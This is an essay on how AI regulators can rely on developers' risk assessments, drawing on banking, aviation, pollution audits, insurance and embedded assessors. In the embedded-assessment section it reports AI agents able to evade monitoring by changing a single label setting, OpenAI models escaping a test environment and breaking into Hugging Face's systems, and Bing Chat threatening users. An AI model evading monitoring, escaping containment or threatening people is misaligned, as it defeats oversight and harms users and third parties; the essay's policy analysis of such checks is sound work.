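The European Union leaves officials more room to disagree. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. Following the code is not conclusive evidence that the company has complied with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information,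 inspect models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code also requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can do without independent evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if the developer cannot find any after reasonable efforts. The developer will usually be the first to judge whether an exception applies.

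| Rules | Where officials get the facts | Whose judgment sets the duty |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer's summaries and incident reports | The developer's, through its framework |
| New York | The same, plus anything the state office requires by rule | The developer's, through its framework |
| Illinois | The developer's reports and a yearly outside audit | The developer's, through its framework |
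| EU code | An unredacted framework, the developer's reports and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | The developer's at first, but the AI Office can disagree |

The EU code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a probability distribution. Within a few years, the AI Office could score these forecasts to assess how well developers judge, although the forecasts concern capabilities and not harm.

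### The argument for deference

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Regulators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they act too late. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

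This is a case for partial deference. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report inspired the law, also wanted independent checks on risk assessments. Anyone arguing that regulators should accept developers' assessments outright would have to show that developers know the most about the risk, judge it well and report their actual judgments.

Developers know the most about their own models, but a risk estimate also depends on other things, so a regulator can defer to the developer on one part of an estimate and not on another. The 1 in 10,000 figure in the earlier example might combine three estimates: a 1 in 200 chance that a capable group attempts an attack that year, a 1 in 10 chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 1 in 5 chance that the model's help makes the difference. The developer is well placed to estimate how often its safeguards fail, but an intelligence agency probably knows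 more about how many groups will try. If the agency put the chance of an attempt at 1 in 20 and accepted the other two estimates, the total would rise to 1 in 1,000.

The claim that developers judge well has much weaker support. NASA's managers and the paid advisers in the conflict-of-interest experiments had good information and still favoured the convenient answer, and no one has a record of how accurate AI developers' forecasts have been. Relying on developers' assessments could also make their judgment worse. A developer gains little from a low risk estimate used only for internal planning, but a great deal from one that decides whether it may release a model. Even a developer with a good record under lenient rules might become less reliable once the rules depended on its estimates.

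Developers also don't always report what they know. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. California's and New York's bans on misleading statements discourage outright falsehoods, but a short summary can leave out a lot without being false.

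### What an interested expert can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gives the standard economic model of how much a decision-maker can learn from an expert who wants a different decision. The model assumes that the expert can say anything without penalty and that nobody can check it.

In an adapted version of their main example, a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the regulator wants to require care equal to the risk. The developer knows the risk but would prefer care to be 0.05 lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer facing a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55. A regulator that expected this would add 0.05, so the developer would report 0.50, and so on until the reports were uninformative.

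Reports that use rough risk categories can remain credible, because a developer that wants to understate the risk has to move down a whole category. With a disagreement of 0.05, the most informative arrangement has three categories.

| Developer's message | Actual risk | Care the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

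A developer facing a risk of 0.60 wants care of 0.55. Saying "medium" gets it 0.70 and saying "low" gets it 0.27, which is further from what it wants, so it tells the truth. In general, if the two sides disagree by b, the number of distinguishable messages N can't exceed the largest whole number for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05, the developer can use at most three messages, because the value must be below 1, and three messages give 0.6 while four give 1.2. Once b reaches 0.25, even two messages are too many, and the regulator learns nothing from the developer's report.

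In this example, "low" covers more than half of the possible risks, while "high" covers only 13%. A developer's warnings are therefore more precise than its reassurances when it wants to take less care than the regulator wants. This may be part of why published ratings such as "very low" are vague, though developers also have legal reasons to avoid numbers.

A sincerely optimistic developer is easier to deal with, because a regulator that knows the developer's optimism factor (k) can scale up its reports without losing information. But if the regulator knows only that k is equally likely to be 1 or 1/8, a report of 1 in 8,000 could mean a risk of 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 1,000. The developer may also stop being candid once it learns about the correction, because it will think the regulator is exaggerating the danger. It then has the same reason to shade its reports as the expert in Crawford and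 Sobel's model.

Under this theory, letting the developer decide can work better than asking for its opinion. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that delegating a decision often works better than relying on an interested expert's advice. With a disagreement of 0.05, the three messages leave the regulator with a mean squared error of about 0.016. If the developer chose the level of care, the error would fall to 0.05², or 0.0025, because its bias causes less error than the vagueness of its messages.

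Letting the developer decide is better than having the regulator act on its own guess until their disagreement reaches about 0.29. So California's choice to let developers write their own thresholds could be right if developers' idea of acceptable risk is close to the public's. The theory gives no reason to think it is, and a company that would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster could accept a very different level of risk than the public would.

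### When banks measured their own risk

Banking offers the best evidence of what happens when a legal duty depends on a company's own risk estimate. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, large banks could use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital their loans required. A bank that estimated lower risk needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve the models first, so banks had less freedom than AI developers have under SB 53.

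In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared American banks' estimates of the probability that a borrower would default on a large loan the banks shared. Since the borrower is the same, differences between the estimates must come from the banks. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Across a whole portfolio, the gap was as large as one percentage point, enough to improve a typical portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33%.

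The estimates from banks short of capital also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. They therefore seem to have been less informative as well as more biased, so a fixed correction would not have fully repaired them. But because the method compares banks with each other, it can't reveal an error that they all share.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng compared the risk estimates of 18 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe with the banks' later trading losses, using data from 2002 to 2012. Each bank estimated a daily trading loss that it expected to exceed on only one day in 100. If the estimates were accurate, losses would exceed them about 0.63 times a quarter. After a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its estimates about 1.3 more times in the following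 quarter. Underreporting was most frequent when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined German banks, which switched to their own risk models in stages, so a bank might have some loans under its models and others under fixed rules at the same time. Banks systematically underreported risk under the models, especially when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, their estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than those under fixed rules, although they required less capital.

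Banks also charged higher interest on those loans, according to the earlier version. That suggests they knew the loans were risky and deliberately told the regulator otherwise. Like the securitisation managers' house purchases, the interest rates show what people believed when their own money was at stake, but the house purchases suggested honest misjudgement rather than concealment.

Regulators reduced their reliance on banks' models but didn't end it. A 2017 revision of the Basel agreement limits how far a bank's own models can lower its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital. The total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give.

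### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also rely on the companies they regulate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets selected Boeing employees approve much of the company's work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down.

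An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, found that Boeing's safety analysis had assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing didn't share this with the FAA. The company later gave MCAS much greater control over the aircraft, and some of the officials responsible for assessing the MAX didn't know about the change.

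When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it accepted Boeing's judgment about pilots without having the facts that contradicted it. The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf should have provided those facts, but in a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's documentation and third-party validation as a model for AI. The MAX case suggests that the validators should not work for the manufacturer.

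An independent estimate did not solve the problem either. After the first crash, the FAA calculated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed three months later.

### How far the analogies carry

Bank regulators could check trading forecasts against results every day. Under the Basel rules, a bank's capital requirement rises if its trading losses exceed its one-in-100-day forecast on five or more of 250 trading days. A bank with accurate forecasts has about an 11% chance of reaching five, while a bank whose losses exceed the forecast three times as often as they should has an 87% chance. Regulators can therefore catch most threefold errors within a year, but banks still underreported their risk.

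Suppose an AI developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per release when it is really 3 in 10,000. Events are very unlikely to expose the error, because the first catastrophe would come, on average, after more than 3,000 releases. Aircraft fall in between, since two crashes within five months were enough to show that Boeing's assumption was wrong.

Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. If they are right, a regulator has no reason to defer to a developer's estimate or to put much faith in its own. It can still defer to developers on how often everyday failures occur, such as users getting past a safeguard, because these happen often enough to count.

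The comparison with banks may also be too harsh on AI developers. Every small reduction in a bank's risk estimate reduced the capital it had to hold. Under SB 53, a slightly lower estimate usually saves a developer nothing unless it keeps a model below one of the developer's own thresholds. The banking evidence is therefore a better guide to what would happen if legislatures attached expensive duties to developers' estimates than to how AI companies behave today. Based on that evidence, the companies under the most financial pressure would understate their risks the most, and their estimates would also become less informative.

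AI developers are also harder to supervise than banks because each developer assesses a model that only it has studied in depth. Plosser and Santos could compare several banks' risk estimates for the same borrower. Regulators can ask AI developers to run the same tests, but they can't yet get equally well-informed opinions of one unreleased model from several companies.

### When the regulator knows less

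A regulator would not necessarily do better by substituting its own judgment for the developer's. Before banks used their own models, international rules required the same capital for almost every corporate loan, so a bank could replace safe borrowers with risky ones and earn more without holding more capital. In 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to take over all the certification work that manufacturers did. The following year, Congress tightened the rules for delegating this work to manufacturers but let the practice continue.

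AI regulators are short of expertise too, and recruit from the same small group of people as the companies. Of the people who worked on Ziosi's report, one has since joined the California office that receives developers' risk summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Hiring such people would help a regulator understand the evidence, but they may share some of the industry's assumptions.

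A regulator can average a developer's risk estimate with its own rather than accept it outright or ignore it. In the earlier comparison, the developer's estimates were 3.2 times too low and had a mean squared error of 0.34, while the regulator's were unbiased but less consistent and had a mean squared error of 0.64. If their random errors are independent, a weighted average that gives the developer's estimate about two-thirds of the weight has a mean squared error of 0.22. If the developer's estimates were ten times too low, they should get a little over a third of the weight.

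How much a regulator should rely on a developer's risk assessment depends partly on whether the developer gains from being believed. A developer that reports a serious danger in its own unreleased model gives up revenue, so a regulator can usually act on the warning before making its own estimate. A reassuring report about the same model needs evidence that someone outside the company has checked. A developer may also profit if the regulator believes its warnings about competitors' models.

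## Ways to use developers' knowledge without relying on their judgment

A regulator that wants a second opinion on a model's risk has to get the developer's information to someone who gains nothing from a low estimate. Several arrangements are meant to do this, and each addresses some problems better than others.

| Arrangement | Who judges the risk | Fault it addresses best |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | An auditor | Concealment |
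| Assessors inside the company | Independent specialists | Concealment and deliberate ignorance |
| Insurance | An insurer | Sincere optimism |
| Penalties for not investigating | A court, after harm | Deliberate ignorance |
| Scored forecasts | Anyone who compares them with events | Sincere optimism |
| Protection for dissenting staff | A board or regulator that hears them | Concealment |
| Private certification | A licensed private body | Sincere optimism, if the body is strict |

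### Who chooses the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which can work badly, as it did in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a certified auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its certificate for a false report. Despite these rules, some auditors were probably inventing their readings, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while measuring everything properly cost around 40,000 at a typical plant.

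*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two regions. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

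Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from the regulator.

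The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because rechecking alone would do little if plants could still rehire lenient auditors, and higher pay alone would not stop bribes. Their argument fits the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which advisers on a flat fee still favoured their clients. Rechecking is powerful once auditors have something to lose, since an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked.

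The experiment mostly dealt with concealment, because an auditor who invents a reading knows it is false. It also dealt with quantities that two laboratories can measure and agree on. A regulator could repeat an AI auditor's tests in the same way, but could not so easily recheck the auditor's opinion that a risk is "low".

Developers covered by Illinois's new audit rule will hire the auditor themselves, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, contracts would be standardised so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and people moving between auditing and industry in either direction would face a waiting period. The paper also calls for new ways of paying auditors and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

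Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, from lower levels at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to a highest level at which auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for developers of advanced AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the top two levels, so for now a company could still hide some things from even a good audit.

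### Assessors inside the company

Most outside testers have examined AI models remotely, which tells them little about how a company uses and monitors its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent assessors work in the developer's offices with about the same access as its own risk staff. Other dangerous industries already have something similar. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

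In the first trial, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One part of the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting removed the label, so an agent could have avoided the monitoring. A ban on misleading statements could not have revealed this flaw, because Anthropic did not know about it.

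The second trial followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

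Both companies have since promised closer scrutiny. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings. METR's October study of Anthropic's research speed surprised outside forecasters, which shows how much inside information can matter.

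OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

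OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and it expects to deepen the arrangement.

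Limited access may prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models would act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. That right is valuable because readers could otherwise mistake an inconclusive assessment for one that found no problems.

Ramakrishnan's doubts about finding independent expert witnesses apply to these evaluators too. They depend on the companies for access, so they have a strong reason not to upset them. Many of their founders and staff also came from AI companies and may still have shares or friends there. Such an evaluator may knowingly go easy on a company, or may sincerely share its optimism.

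Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. This removes one source of bias, but the company still decides who gets access. Close contact may also weaken assessors' independence over time, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work on site review the assessors' findings. They also want assessors to keep editorial control and to state whether any redaction affects their conclusions.

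A legislature could go further by giving assessors a legal right of access and letting a regulator choose them. It would struggle to copy Gujarat's random assignment, because few organisations can do this work. But requiring companies to admit assessors would remove a disadvantage of the voluntary system, in which a company that admits them risks embarrassment and lawsuits that a more secretive rival avoids.

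### What a premium can reveal

An insurer backs its estimate of a risk with money. Suppose a developer puts the annual chance of a $1 billion accident at 1 in 10,000, but insurers charge $5 million a year to cover it. If half of that goes to their costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, the insurers are acting as though the chance were 1 in 400. Outsiders can see from the price that the insurers put the risk 25 times higher than the developer does.

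Insurance can work even when a developer sincerely underestimates the risk, because the premium does not depend on the developer's beliefs. But an optimistic developer will not buy it voluntarily. The developer in this example thinks that cover priced at $5 million is worth only $100,000. Customers, lenders or the law would have to require it, as in Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance.

Insurance also discourages concealment, because an insurer may refuse to pay if the developer hid important facts when it applied. But a developer can't disclose a danger it never looked for, so this rule may even encourage developers not to look, unless the insurer makes testing a condition of cover.

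The greatest difficulty is the lack of past catastrophe claims. An insurer that has covered AI developers for a combined 100 years without a catastrophe still cannot rule out an annual chance of about 3% at the usual 95% confidence. For a $1 billion policy, expected claims could be anything from almost nothing to $30 million a year. Insurers may charge far more than the risk justifies or refuse to cover it.

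According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, courts' liability decisions in the United States had become so unpredictable by the 1980s that makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment could not afford insurance or could not get it at all. Insurers' attempts to exclude AI from liability policies are a poor independent check on developers' risk judgments, because insurers may think AI is dangerous or may simply not know how to price it.

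Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions. They also want governments to buy AI only from developers whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks. But an insurer has no reason to study losses beyond the limit of its policy. When the United States began to promote commercial nuclear power in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and Congress agreed in 1957 to provide up to $500 million more. AI insurers would probably also leave the worst disasters to the government, so outsiders could learn nothing about the risk of those disasters from insurance premiums.

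### Penalties for not looking

Under ordinary damages rules, a developer can benefit financially from not knowing its product's risks, because test records help victims win lawsuits. Ramakrishnan suggests ways for legislatures to change this. A developer that lost an injury case would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. It would also owe extra if it had not employed competent, independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk. After certain catastrophes, the officers and directors of a company without such evaluators would have to pay for the harm themselves. Similar penalties could apply if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable rival used and that would probably have prevented the disaster.

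In the earlier example, a developer refused a free test because running it would have doubled victims' chance of winning. Adding 30% to the damages owed by an untested developer would make the test worthwhile. The same 30% is enough for both an unbiased developer and one with k = 1/8, because optimism shrinks expected damages by the same proportion with and without the test.

Optimism matters when a test costs money, as most do. If the test cost 5, an unbiased developer would run it once the extra damages reached about 120% of the ordinary amount, but the developer with k = 1/8 would not run it until the extra damages reached nearly 250%. A penalty for not investigating is meant to deter deliberate ignorance, but sincere optimism makes it less effective.

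Personal liability may suffer less from this problem. Suppose an executive with a fortune of $50 million thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. The executive expects to lose only $500, but hiring evaluators avoids even that loss at the company's expense, so an optimist has reason to hire them too. The threat would be weaker if the company could cover its executives' losses or buy insurance for them, so the law would have to restrict both. Executives might also look for the most agreeable evaluator who still counted as competent and independent.

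All these penalties require someone to win a lawsuit first. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection". A company with $5 billion in assets that has caused $20 billion of harm is heading for bankruptcy, so it has little more to lose by rushing out a dangerous product that might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability could fully solve these problems, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

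### Keeping score

A regulator could also ask a developer for probability forecasts before a release and compare them with what happens. The Brier score measures the forecasts' mean squared error, so lower scores are better. Suppose a developer and an outside assessor each make four forecasts about the three months after a launch.

| Event | Developer | Assessor | Outcome | Developer's squared error | Assessor's squared error |
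|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers break the main safeguard | 10% | 50% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| The model evades internal monitoring | 5% | 20% | No | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| A new test reveals a dangerous capability | 20% | 40% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| The developer has to report a serious incident | 2% | 10% | No | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the developer did worse than somebody who knew nothing about the model. Four forecasts are too few to prove bias, but a developer that saw such results after every launch would find it harder to stay optimistic.

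The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. If a developer believes that an event has a 30% chance, its expected score is 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.25 if it reports 10%. That difference is trivial compared with the value of a launch, so it will not deter concealment unless something important depends on the score. For example, a regulator could require more outside testing from developers with poor records.

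Brier scores, which grade forecasts by their squared error, are almost useless for catastrophes. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per release, an honest forecast of 1 in 1,000 has a squared error of one millionth after each safe release, while a forecast of 1 in 100,000 has an error of only one ten-billionth. The forecaster who understates the risk therefore has the better record until the first disaster, and by then it is too late to learn from the score.

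Regulators would have to ask about more frequent events, such as failed safeguards, and choose the questions themselves, because a developer allowed to choose could fill its record with easy ones. The developer might also affect the outcomes, for instance by postponing a test until after the deadline. Assessors inside the company could help with both problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors ask researchers whether current methods for controlling models will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. If the questions defined "reliable" precisely, a regulator could score the answers within a year.

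### Employees who disagree

The researchers making those forecasts may already disagree with their company's published view of the risk. If management hides or softens their warnings, the quickest remedy is to let them speak to someone other than management.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must let them report dangers anonymously within the company, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least every three months. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job has to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly covers illegal conduct and so may not protect reports about a model that is very dangerous but legal.

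Companies can also use money to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after *Vox* reported it. Legal protection against dismissal would not have helped these employees, because they had already chosen to leave.

Assessors inside a company give worried employees someone else to tell, provided the two can talk freely. NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But an employee who wants to report a manager is unlikely to want the company involved.

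Safety staff can also report to someone who is not responsible for the launch. After the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, the official investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle programme's schedule or costs. Similarly, an AI developer's head of safety could report to the board, which could set the safety budget and that person's pay. This would help less if the board's members were also eager for the launch.

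A regulator can infer very little from one employee's complaint. Suppose 200 employees have seen the evidence about a model, and each has a 1% chance of complaining if the model is safe and a 10% chance if it is dangerous. Somebody will complain about a safe model 87% of the time. But twenty complaints would be alarming, because a safe model would produce only two on average. A single whistleblower's documents may be more useful than the complaint itself, since other people can judge them.

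Protecting employees who dissent does little to correct optimism that everyone shares, because nobody sees anything to report. It also can't help if the company never ran the tests that would have worried its staff.

### Private certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposes that private bodies judge developers' safety. A government commission would license these bodies, and each would write its own standards and audit its clients once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. Those that met the standards could not be sued for harm that users caused with their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would still be liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped during a test.

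Ball expects several competing certifiers to find better and cheaper ways to check AI systems than a single agency would. A specialised certifier might also understand a developer's private information better than a court could. Because the developer has to meet someone else's standard, its own optimism matters less.

Certifiers may compete for business by being lenient. In Gujarat's old system, auditors could win business by gaining a reputation for favourable reports. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

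Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove legal protection from all its clients. If one client's model caused a major disaster, a careful developer using the same certifier could lose its protection too. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known for low standards.

The effect of this threat depends on how likely developers think a disaster is. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer 2 a year but adds a 1% annual chance of losing protection worth 400. An unbiased developer expects to lose 4 a year and chooses a stricter certifier. A developer with k = 1/8 expects to lose 0.5 a year and chooses the lenient one, so the developers that most need strict supervision would be the most likely to avoid it. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence if most of the industry used that certifier.

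A lenient certifier would do more damage than a lenient auditor, because victims of misuse would also lose their right to sue. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

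Under all of these measures, developers would still choose their certifiers. The commission could instead assign developers to certifiers, pay the certifiers from a common fund and recheck a sample of their work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Certifiers could still compete to develop better tests, but they would have to impress the commission instead of the companies they judge.
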